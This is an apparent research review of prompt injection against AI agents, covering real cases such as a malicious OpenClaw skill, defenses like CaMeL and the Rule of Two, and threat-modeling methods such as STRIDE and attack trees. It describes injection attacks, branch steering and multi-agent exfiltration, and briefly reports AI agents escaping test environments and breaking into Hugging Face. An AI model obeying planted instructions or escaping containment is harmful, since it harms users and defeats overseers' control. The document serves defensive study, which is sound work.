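One attack on OpenClaw users came closer to prompt injection. Someone published a skill that supposedly provided financial data. Its instructions told the agent that the user first had to install another program, which was malware. The agent could pass this on to the user as ordinary advice. The attacker did not have to get past OpenClaw's checks on commands, because the user would run the program. Suwansathit and colleagues treat this as an attack through skills. It could also count as prompt injection because an outsider's text steered the model, although the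 user had chosen to install the skill and the agent was supposed to follow it. The researchers do not report how many people installed the malware.

This case shows that at least one real attacker, not just researchers, has used text in an agent's context window against its user. It doesn't show how common such attacks are, and the way Suwansathit and colleagues classified it suggests that a search for "prompt injection" could miss similar cases.

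Prompt injection can also go unrecorded because developers don't agree that it is a flaw in their product. When someone reported the problem with LlamaIndex's database feature, a developer replied, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", and added that the project's policy generally excluded SQL vulnerabilities from bounties and CVE numbers. This flaw did get a CVE number, but the policy would discourage people from reporting similar ones. A developer of Langflow, a tool for building agents, likewise thought administrators should be responsible for deciding who could run code.

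These developers have a point, because an agent that writes and tests software has to be able to run code, and one that cleans up a computer has to be able to delete files. If an attacker misuses that ability by manipulating the model, there may be no single line of code for the developer to correct. A researcher may then consider the attack a serious vulnerability while the person who would have to file the advisory considers it normal operation.

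Flaws of this kind also last longer. According to the figures in Shen and colleagues, 46% of the vulnerabilities in which an application passed unchecked model output to a tool (24 of 52) could still be exploited after the developers had tried to fix them, compared with 11% of the other vulnerabilities (19 of 169). LangChain, another popular toolkit, tried to block dangerous code that a model might write, but researchers repeatedly found ways around the filter. The developers eventually moved the feature into a package labeled experimental. Advisory counts give a flaw like this the same weight as one that a developer fixed quickly and permanently.

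### Frequency and severity

Even a complete count of attacks would not show which threat deserves the most attention. If one kind of attack happens a tenth as often as another but does twenty times as much damage each time, it causes twice as much damage in total. The LiteLLM backdoor might be one row in a database, the same as a flaw that nobody ever exploited.

Severity scores help only a little. Shen and colleagues used CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, and found an average of 9.24 for code injection and 6.73 for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Only some of the code-injection flaws could be exploited through prompt injection, and the average doesn't separate them from the rest. The scores also rate what an attacker could do with a flaw rather than actual attacks. To compare prompt injection with stolen credentials or a faulty login check,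 researchers would need to know how much each had harmed its victims, and neither Shen and colleagues nor Suwansathit and colleagues collected that information.

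## How does the chosen threat model shape the defenses that get built?

Nobody can yet rank prompt injection against other threats by the harm it causes, but developers still have to defend their agents, and their assumptions shape what they build. Suppose a stranger's message tells the email assistant to forward private mail. A developer who thinks the problem is that text can fool the model will try to make the model harder to fool. One who expects some message to fool it eventually will block the assistant from sending private mail to strangers, whatever it has read.

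### Where to put the defense

Model-level defenses are meant to make the model itself resist or detect manipulation. Developers can train a model to give a web page less authority than the user, or have another model inspect incoming text and remove anything that looks like an instruction. Lighter methods repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or mark that text to show the model where it came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls filters and markings "input-level" defenses because they leave the main model unchanged. But they also generally rely on what a model has learned, and they offer no hard guarantee.

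System-level defenses limit what the agent can do regardless of what the model decides. Under least privilege, the simplest of these defenses, an assistant that only sorts mail cannot send any. If the job requires sending, a component outside the model, which security engineers call a reference monitor, can check each request against written rules before allowing it. Checking requests one by one isn't always enough, because an assistant may have good reasons both to read a salary file and to write to outsiders. Information flow control labels data with its origin and tracks the labels, so a rule can stop anything derived from the salary file from reaching an outside address.

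The choice of threat model also affects which other threats the defense happens to cover. Some of OpenClaw's flaws let a stranger give the agent orders by taking an approved user's name. An injection filter would not stop this, because the agent was supposed to obey that user, but a limit on which files the agent can open would still apply. However, access rules won't stop a hostile email from distorting the assistant's summary of it, while better training might.

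### The case for improving the model

Training can measurably reduce the success of attacks. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), researchers gave Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model further training and tested it on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.24% of the time against the original model, 0.91% after one stage of training, and never after another. The trained model also completed 28% to 32% of users' tasks under attack, up from 25%. However, the original model failed at most tasks, whether they came from users or attackers, which probably kept the attackers' success rate low from the start. InjecAgent had found a larger drop in attack success between GPT-4, a stronger model, and a version of it trained to use tools.

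Model-level defenses are easy to adopt, since a developer can switch to a better-trained model without redesigning the product. They can also apply rules that depend on meaning. A reference monitor can easily block emails to unknown addresses, but a rule against sharing "sensitive" information requires a judgment about what is sensitive.

Willison (2025) reported in *New prompt injection papers* that many published defenses failed under adaptive testing, in which attackers keep revising their attacks to suit the defense. He is also suspicious of "guardrail" products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is about 64%.

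Whether a filter that stops 95% of attacks is good enough depends on the threat model. A determined attacker with their own copy of the product can try messages until one works, then send only that one. If someone instead sends the same untested message to thousands of strangers' assistants, the filter may protect most of them. A bank might reasonably consider the filter inadequate while the maker of a shopping assistant considers it a great improvement.

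### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent's security should not depend on how well its model behaves. Its case against relying on model-level defenses is mostly historical. Attackers repeatedly got past the defenses of image classifiers, and they have done the same to language models with little more effort. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade model-based methods of separating instructions from data, an extrapolation that the record supports.

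An operating system runs programs without trusting them, and the paper argues that developers should treat models the same way. The model may plan and propose actions, but a reference monitor permits or refuses each one under a policy set by an authorized user, administrator or developer. Nothing the agent reads can widen the policy by itself. If the monitor blocks a prohibited action, the paper does not consider it a security violation, even if an attacker completely controlled the model. The monitor must also withstand direct attacks by the model. The paper applies these principles to eleven real attacks on agents.

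The policy restricts actions whatever their cause, so the proposal also covers models that make mistakes or pursue their own aims. It isn't designed to stop models from flattering users, inventing facts or deceiving people, or to address broader questions of existential risk.

The hardest part is writing the policy. An Android app has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with every request. If the user asks the email assistant to "deal with Thursday's meeting", someone has to decide whether that includes canceling the meeting. A model could translate the request into a policy, but the policy might be wrong, and the monitor would enforce it anyway.

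Information flow control has a similar difficulty. When a model reads ten documents, engineers can currently only assume that its answer depends on all ten. Soon every piece of data carries every label, and the labels no longer help distinguish safe uses from unsafe ones. The paper presents both difficulties as open research problems.

The paper supports combining model-level defenses with system-level controls, provided that something outside the model authorizes protected actions. It acknowledges that model-level defenses can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that system-level controls take engineering effort and make systems slower and less useful. But it argues that robust models would not remove the need for these controls, because a model may misread what the user authorized, and may refuse an action on one run but take it on another. Adding a second model as a guard helps,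 but attackers can prepare a separate attack on each model and get past both.

This is persuasive for prohibitions that people can state precisely, but less so for ambiguous requests, because translating an unclear request into a formal policy doesn't make it clear.

Others object that a sufficiently capable model will find a way out of any container. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which the paper attributes to incomplete enforcement rather than to containment itself. But that could explain any escape, since somebody must always have missed a path. The paper's argument about repairs is better. People can read an explicit rule, check the code that enforces it, and tighten it without permitting anything they had already prohibited, whereas retraining a model gives no assurance that earlier prohibitions will still hold.

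### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, puts much of this into practice. It builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In that design, a privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model that cannot use them.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL's privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. A hostile line in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model writes the program before the email is fetched and never reads the email.

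The line could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this weakness. CaMeL deals with it by running the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a rule before every tool call. Because the address here came from an email, the rule might require the user's approval to send the message unless the address is already on a trusted list.

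CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan, however the attacker words it. The rules also offer protection against misuse of planned actions, but only if someone has written suitable rules.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its threat model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL trusts the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes several resulting gaps. An attacker who tricks the user into entering a harmful request reaches the privileged model directly. CaMeL also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so a summary could repeat a hostile instruction that the user then carries out. And an attacker can infer a secret from how long a program runs or how often it contacts a website, much as Kocher recovered keys from decryption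 times.

In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's creators wrote that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". They added that users would have to write and maintain the rules, and might tire of constant requests for approval.

### What CaMeL costs

Tallam and Miller give an early figure of 67% for the share of AgentDojo tasks that CaMeL completed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks while performing tasks at a level comparable to an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system completed 59 and let a small number of attacks through. The SecureClaw team had adapted CaMeL to fit its test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

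Results on security are more consistent. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested several defenses on five models, with both fixed and newly generated attacks, and CaMeL kept the attack success rate in single digits throughout. How much CaMeL reduces task completion also seems to depend on the model that writes the plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an extended version of CaMeL tended to reduce task completion less as models improved, and only modestly for the strongest ones.

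AgentDojo may still understate how much capability agents lose under CaMeL. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, the user's request fully specifies most AgentDojo tasks, which suits a system that plans everything in advance. If the user asks the email assistant to do whatever Maria's latest message says, the steps are in the message, which the privileged model cannot read. Some designers openly accept this kind of loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs explicitly prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

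Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans that anticipated what might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. They report that the protected agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. On a single attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%.

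Attackers could also influence which branch the agent took. For example, if a plan included closing any cookie notice, an advertisement that looked like one could lead the agent to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and the extra checks they tried did not reliably stop it. These attacks could succeed without violating CaMeL's guarantee because the agent was still following its plan.

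CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. CaMeL trusts its user, so an agent that receives work from another agent trusts that agent's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator both treated it as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which took the planted text as part of its instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

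Applying CaMeL to each agent separately cut the attack success rate on a benchmark for such systems from 12.9% to 0.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues examined which assumption the guarantee relied on and found an attack that violated it, a weakness that was not apparent from the low score. Their extended version keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents, and no attack on the benchmark succeeded against it.

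CaMeL's rules also check only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. No single call breaks that rule. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole plan before it starts and can send a faulty plan back to the model for correction.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

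Developers who don't want to rebuild their agents can follow simpler rules about which abilities to combine. One such rule, from Willison, is to avoid the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile message, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them blocks this attack. Willison wrote the rule partly for people who connect tools from different makers, because no vendor can fix a dangerous combination that a user assembles.

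The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files, but cannot contact anyone, passes the test even though a hostile page might make it delete everything. Willison acknowledged this limitation when he welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which addresses it.

Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
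- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. For an email assistant, a developer could accept mail only from trusted senders, remove access to the real inbox, or require approval before the assistant writes to anyone new. Meta borrowed the form of the rule from Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser. Willison (2025) quotes the 2019 advice in *Chromium Docs* to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege.

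Willison then noticed that Meta's diagram labeled an agent "safe" if it read untrusted text and could change things but had no access to private data. He argued that such an agent could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" meant any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to one could only change things in a sandbox or similarly isolated environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". This definition makes the rule more defensible but harder to apply, because the developer has to identify beforehand every system that matters to the user's security.

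Meta lists several problems that its rule does not address, including agents' mistakes, false statements, spam and excessive privileges. The rule also leaves out less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. One of Meta's approved examples is a coding agent that reads only trusted sources and can change a company's working systems. The rule offers no protection if that agent misunderstands its task.

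Neither rule covers flaws in the software that is supposed to enforce it. A developer who accepts mail only from trusted senders depends on code that identifies senders, and OpenClaw's equivalent code trusted anyone who used the right name. The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time, but Greshake and colleagues showed that an attack can persist in an agent's notes. To follow the rule properly, a developer would have to treat those notes as untrusted input whenever earlier sessions had handled hostile text.

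### What developers combine in practice

By mid-2026, the big AI companies were recommending both kinds of defense. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry group of AI developers, describes training models to rank instructions by source and using classifiers to flag attacks. It also recommends sandboxes, limits on network access, monitoring by the program that runs the agent, and directories of vetted tools. Some products offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent can browse without the user's credentials.

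The brief says that security should not rely on detection alone, and cites CaMeL as a design with deterministic guarantees. It also expresses doubt that deterministic controls alone can balance security and usefulness. The main attack methods it covers are prompt injection, gradual corruption of an agent's memory, and compromised tools. It refers developers to existing standards for infrastructure security and lists managing agents' identities as an open question. The brief is a useful description of what companies recommend, but it doesn't measure how many follow the advice or how well it works.

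CaMeL, the Rule of Two and the practices in the brief all use human approval for some actions that the rules cannot settle. Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through these requests without reading them, which would create an illusion of oversight. A model can judge the actions instead, as in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which also uses permission rules and an optional sandbox. In 2026 Anthropic made its "auto mode" the default on several plans, which Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, took as a sign of the company's confidence. Using a model for approval avoids reviewer fatigue, but the agent's security then depends once again on a model's resistance to manipulation.

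## How do structured threat-modeling methods work, and how much do they find?

People can only design defenses against threats they have thought of. CaMeL's designers considered hostile emails, but OpenClaw's developers overlooked the possibility that a stranger could take an approved user's name. Structured threat-modeling methods are meant to expose such omissions before an attacker does. They give people a fixed series of questions, so the analysis depends less on what they already worried about.

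### STRIDE

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams a list of six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE, to consider when designing a product. Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the paper appeared in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade. He and Schneier had written about smart cards at around the same time, and he describes the two of them as experts who had thought hard and were sharing their results. Kohnfelder and Garg were instead writing for product teams who would have to do the thinking themselves.

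The examples below come from their paper. The last column gives the property that guards against each threat, as listed in *Threat Modeling*, a later Microsoft guide by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues.

| Threat | What happens | Example | Property that guards against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as a valid user or system | A web page imitates the login screen and collects passwords | Authentication |
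| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | An attacker alters data as it crosses a network | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because nobody can trace it | A user deletes sensitive files, and the system keeps no record of it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Someone sees information they should not | An intruder reads unencrypted data in transit | Confidentiality |
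| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable | One program takes up all the processor's time | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | A missing check lets someone join the administrators' group | Authorization |

STRIDE's categories overlap. *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, by a Microsoft engineer, warns that they are not a rigorous classification, since someone who gains extra privileges can use them to tamper with data. The overlap matters when counting threats, but it does little harm in a list meant to remind people what to look for.

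In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg, who invented STRIDE, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on the system, so accidents counted too. They also listed dangers that software alone could not fully address, including the "rogue administrator", about whom they thought Microsoft could do very little. An abusive partner who controls a smart lock is a rogue administrator, but this danger was not one of the six threats that teams using STRIDE learned to ask about.

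Microsoft later combined the list with a diagram of how data moves through a system. In *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, Shostack calls this "STRIDE per element" and says non-experts can use it. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) helped teach it to developers and testers, who were often new to the security terms.

The diagram has four kinds of element. Processes are running programs, data stores are files and databases, data flows connect them, and "interactors" are the people and outside systems at the edges. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. A process can suffer all six kinds of threat. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors to spoofing and repudiation. The size of the job therefore follows from the diagram:

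questions = 6 × processes + 3 × (data flows + data stores) + 2 × interactors

Even a small system with two processes, nine data flows, one data store and two interactors produces 46 questions, and each may have several answers.

### One analysis from diagram to threats

Hernan and colleagues work through an example in which an imaginary company, Fabrikam, wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople, analyze them on a central server and produce weekly reports. In the first diagram, results go into a database and nobody reads them. The customer had not mentioned a reader because reading the results was not part of the stated problem. But one rule of thumb is that every data store needs a writer and a reader, so the analyst has to add the reader and consider what could go wrong there.

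The first diagram also showed the programs on the salespeople's laptops. The revised diagram shows everything on the laptop side as an interactor, because an attacker who connects to the server does not have to use Fabrikam's programs.

The analyst then examines the elements one at a time. One data flow carries the list of approved sales systems to the server. Someone who tampered with this list could add a false salesperson, or remove a real one so that person couldn't register sales. Competitors would like to read it, and so might employees who expect layoffs. While examining the list, the analyst may also notice a basic omission they weren't looking for, which is that nobody has decided how salespeople will prove who they are.

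An example of repudiation is a salesperson who overwrites old figures and denies it. An example of denial of service is an attacker who blocks the server on the last day of the quarter, when it would do the most harm. Fabrikam has no language model, so none of these threats is prompt injection, but most of the same questions would apply to an agent that collected the same files.

Hernan and colleagues wrote this example to teach the method and knew what they wanted it to find, so it does not test the method. It also shows how much the analysis depends on the diagram. Their drawing seems to place the analysis database on the same machine as the program that fills it. If the database is on another machine, a data flow that looked internal crosses a network and is about as exposed as the salespeople's connection. An analyst who does not check where the database is will give that flow too little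 attention.

They also acknowledge that checking each part separately cannot prove that the whole system is secure, because joining systems often violates the assumptions behind each one. The three agents that CaMeL protected individually failed in this way when they began to pass work to one another.

### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) starts from the attacker's goal and works backward. In his example, the goal of opening a safe goes at the top of the tree. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. An attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it.

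The analyst next gives each of the lowest items a value, such as "possible" or "impossible", and works upward. A set of alternatives is possible if any one of them is, while a set of joint steps is possible only if all of them are. With Schneier's illustrative values, two attacks remain: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Costs work similarly:

cost of a choice between alternatives = cost of the cheapest one

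cost of joint steps = sum of their costs

The cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the safe's owner pays that person more, which raises the necessary bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. The higher pay adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of getting into the safe, because the attacker would switch methods. Someone who considered only bribery would overestimate the benefit. If the contents are worth $100,000, Schneier suggests worrying only about attacks that cost less than that.

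Different attackers will also use different parts of the tree. A criminal gang may risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to blackmail.

Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, an email encryption program. He concluded that the length of its keys, which people worried about, was probably among the least important influences on its overall security. The tree contained much easier attacks than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the user types or modifying the program on the user's disk. Anderson had found much the same imbalance in cash machines six years earlier, but only after thefts had occurred. Schneier found it by listing possible attacks, without waiting for them to happen.

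If the analyst leaves out a way to attack the safe, the cheapest attack on the tree may cost more than the cheapest one available, so an omission can make the safe look more secure than it is but never less. Schneier recommends having other people add to the tree, possibly over several months, and he acknowledges that everyone may still miss something. He also made up the costs in his safe example. An analyst would have to research them for a real system, and nobody has reliable figures on how much effort a real attacker needs for prompt injection.

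### Known attacks and unacceptable losses

An analyst who cannot think like an attacker can look up known attacks. CAPEC, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification, is a public catalog of ways to attack software, with notes on what each attack requires and how to prevent it. The research organization MITRE maintains it, along with ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. The analyst considers whether each listed attack could work against the system, and can find ones they had never heard of, such as path traversal.

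A catalog contains only attacks that somebody has already described, so in 2021 it could hardly have included prompt injection. But an analyst using a STRIDE diagram might have asked what would happen if an attacker tampered with the text going into a language model, though perhaps without knowing the answer.

STPA-Sec begins at the other end, with the losses that an organization cannot accept. William Young and Nancy Leveson, then both at MIT, adapted it from a method for preventing industrial accidents. The analyst lists the losses and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them, then draws who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst considers four possibilities:

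- Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
- Someone gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

On a train, for example, the command to open the doors is dangerous while the train is moving. The analyst establishes this first, then asks how it could happen. An attacker might send the command, but a broken speed sensor or a confused driver could have the same effect. An analyst who starts with attackers may never consider the sensor. This broader approach requires a good deal of work before anyone has identified a single attack, and the analyst can still leave a loss off the list or a command out of the drawing.

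### Applying the methods to AI agents

Several organizations have adapted these methods to agents, and many of the failures they list are not prompt injection. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems separates security failures from safety failures, and new problems from familiar ones that agents make worse. Its entries include incorrect permissions, poor isolation, exhausted resources, and an organization's gradual loss of knowledge as it hands work to agents. However, its detailed case study is about a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an email plants an instruction in an assistant's memory.

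OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) lists fifteen threats. The analyst decides which apply by asking about the agent's features, such as whether it keeps a memory, uses tools or works with other agents. The threats include manipulation of the agent's goals, identity spoofing, resource overload, untraceable actions, and flooding human reviewers with more requests than they can properly consider. Most of these would be familiar to someone who had used STRIDE.

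The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO (2025) divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its data, the framework that runs the agent, the underlying infrastructure and the other agents it interacts with. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. This partly addresses the problem Hernan and colleagues admitted, that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe.

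*LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to language models and pairs possible threats with OWASP's categories, severity scores and remedies. One threat, "token wasting", got a higher severity score in the STRIDE analysis than the corresponding entry elsewhere in the same review. The two entries describe nearly the same threat, but the STRIDE analysis assumed an attacker with no privileges, while the other entry assumed one with high privileges.

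In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) analyzed a whole application, VulnBank, which is a practice banking system with an AI customer-support service. Its makers deliberately filled it with flaws. The team drew the system's architecture and data flows, gave the drawings to two threat-modeling tools, and compared the resulting threats with the system's 63 known flaws. Ten of the flaws were in the AI customer-support category, and the rest were in other categories, including nine in authentication and authorization.

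VulnBank's developers chose these flaws for teaching, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how common each kind is in real banks. But a team that examined VulnBank only for ways to manipulate its chatbot would have missed most of the known flaws.

### How many threats do people find?

Microsoft had used STRIDE for years before anyone published a measurement of how well it worked. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. The students worked in teams and had ten days, about 50 pages of documentation, and a catalog that broke STRIDE's six categories into specific threats. Two of the researchers then decided which reported threats were correct and which applicable threats each team had missed.

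In the first two years of the study, ten teams took part. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats they should have found. In the third year, four more teams analyzed a version with some security controls and did slightly worse on both measures, at 76% and 31%.

Most teams did worse than the 36% average suggests. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 38 of 60, but the remaining eight averaged about 25%. All ten teams had the same training and catalog, so the method evidently does not make up for differences between the people who use it. Teams that spent longer did not find more correct threats.

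The students did not consider STRIDE difficult, and Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the students had little idea how much they were missing. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, which fits this suspicion, though there were only ten teams.

Teams may have missed many threats because the list was so long. The researchers found no particular threat that everyone forgot, and had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. The catalog contained up to 20 specific threats under denial of service, and teams missed nearly three times as many threats in that category as they found. A full analysis of every element would have produced 214 threats per team on average. At the students' pace of about 33 minutes per correct threat, one person would have needed 7 working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest.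 The teams instead gave one example of each kind of threat, a shortcut that STRIDE's documentation recommends, and the researchers scored them on that basis.

Practicing engineers might do better than students, although the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly received two hours at most. A more basic limitation is that the researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalog, so a realistic threat missing from the catalog would have counted as a mistake. The study is good evidence that people overlook many of the threats in a catalog, but it could not measure how often STRIDE leads people to threats that nobody had listed.

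A less formal comparison from the third year comes closer. Before using STRIDE, the four teams wrote security requirements for the newspaper system, and all of them neglected authentication even though the assignment explicitly asked for it. They assumed that users would log in somehow. After using STRIDE, they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. They also considered how the newspaper should prove its identity to its customers, to prevent scams. STRIDE may account for only part of the improvement, because the teams had more time and practice by then and no other group spent the same time without it.

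Changing the details of the method seems to matter less. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared analyzing the diagram element by element with analyzing it interaction by interaction. According to the summary in Mbaka and Tuma's *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), the teams that worked by interaction did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an older trial with 63 students, attack trees seemed to produce more threats than misuse cases, in which people brainstorm how someone might abuse each function of a system. Scandariato and colleagues note that nobody in that trial checked whether the threats were correct.

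Deciding earlier which threats matter may help with long lists. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared people who considered risk from the beginning with people who left it until the end. The first group found twice as many high-priority threats and described the attacks in more detail. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. The groups were about equally productive, so a count of threats per hour would not have shown the difference. The drawback of considering risk early is that somebody has to judge what is important before the analysis is complete. A team that already believes prompt injection is the main danger might look there first and run out of time for other threats.

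### Threat modeling in New York City

*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) studied threat modeling by people who, unlike students, had a stake in the system they analyzed. In 2017, the researchers introduced threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. None of the participants had used a threat-modeling method before. The 25 who completed the study made up 37% of the staff, and most were technicians such as security engineers.

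The participants learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. Each person identifies the asset their work most depends on, then what that asset needs to function, what could deprive it of those things, and who or what might do so. These threats can include careless users and accidents as well as foreign governments. An hour-long class used the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* as its first example so the instructor wouldn't hint at the city's own problems. Each participant then took up to an hour to apply the method to their own job, with an average of under 37 minutes.

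Together they proposed 147 measures. They said 33% were new, 31% would improve on something already in place, and 36% were already sufficiently in place. Two of the agency's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats identified, although only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. Twelve participants said they had discovered a need or weakness they had never considered. Four realized that the agency relied too heavily on personal relationships and could lose cooperation if the people involved left, a weakness that would probably not appear on a data flow diagram.

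The agency acted on many of the proposals. It installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring, and over the next 120 days the sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them rated critical. Requiring a second proof of identity stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. In a trial program, outside researchers looked for flaws and found three in a public web server.

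These benefits are real, and no classroom experiment could have shown them. But there was no comparison group, so it is less clear how much threat modeling contributed. New sensors on unmonitored computers will detect intruders regardless of why they were installed. Participants might also have come up with many of the same ideas by thinking about their jobs for an uninterrupted hour, without the military terminology.

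Stevens and colleagues can reasonably reply that, although many of the measures were standard advice, the agency had complied with the official rules for years without adopting them. Something about the exercise made people notice and act. The study still couldn't measure what the participants missed, since nobody had a full list of the city's vulnerabilities. It also tested a method that few people use, so the results do not transfer directly to STRIDE or attack trees.

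### Letting AI look for threats

Language models are an obvious candidate for this work because they can go through hundreds of threats without tiring. Adamov and colleagues tested their tool, ThreMoLIA, on VulnBank and on AzureGoat, a deliberately insecure cloud system. ThreMoLIA used OpenAI's GPT-5 with STRIDE, ATLAS, OWASP's lists and other references. They compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which automatically applies STRIDE to a diagram. Both tools received drawings and descriptions of the systems but not the lists of flaws.

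Microsoft's tool found 39 of the 70 known flaws (56%), and ThreMoLIA found 65 (93%). Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI customer-support flaws in VulnBank but did well on familiar web problems such as badly managed sessions. We would expect this if a tool can only produce threats its makers put in its library.

The 93% comes from combining ThreMoLIA's two best runs on VulnBank, for which it had received extra documentation. With only the diagram, it identified 46 of VulnBank's 63 flaws. Adding the seven it found in AzureGoat gives 53 of 70, or 76%. This is a fairer comparison, and ThreMoLIA still has a clear lead. The first addition of documentation raised the VulnBank total to 54, but a further one lowered it to 52.

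There are other reasons for caution. Adamov and colleagues were testing their own product, and an expert had to judge whether each threat matched a flaw. GPT-5's training data might have included both applications, so the team changed the applications' names, but a model could perhaps still recognize a system from its structure. The team also didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would score 100%, although they rightly argue that a threat can be worth considering even if it matches no known flaw.

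*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) was less favorable to AI tools. It compared 56 analyses from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that identify people by physical features such as fingerprints or faces. The tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. Prompt wording mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. The comparison was largely automated and relied on similarity between sentences, so it may have missed some matches that a person would have recognized.

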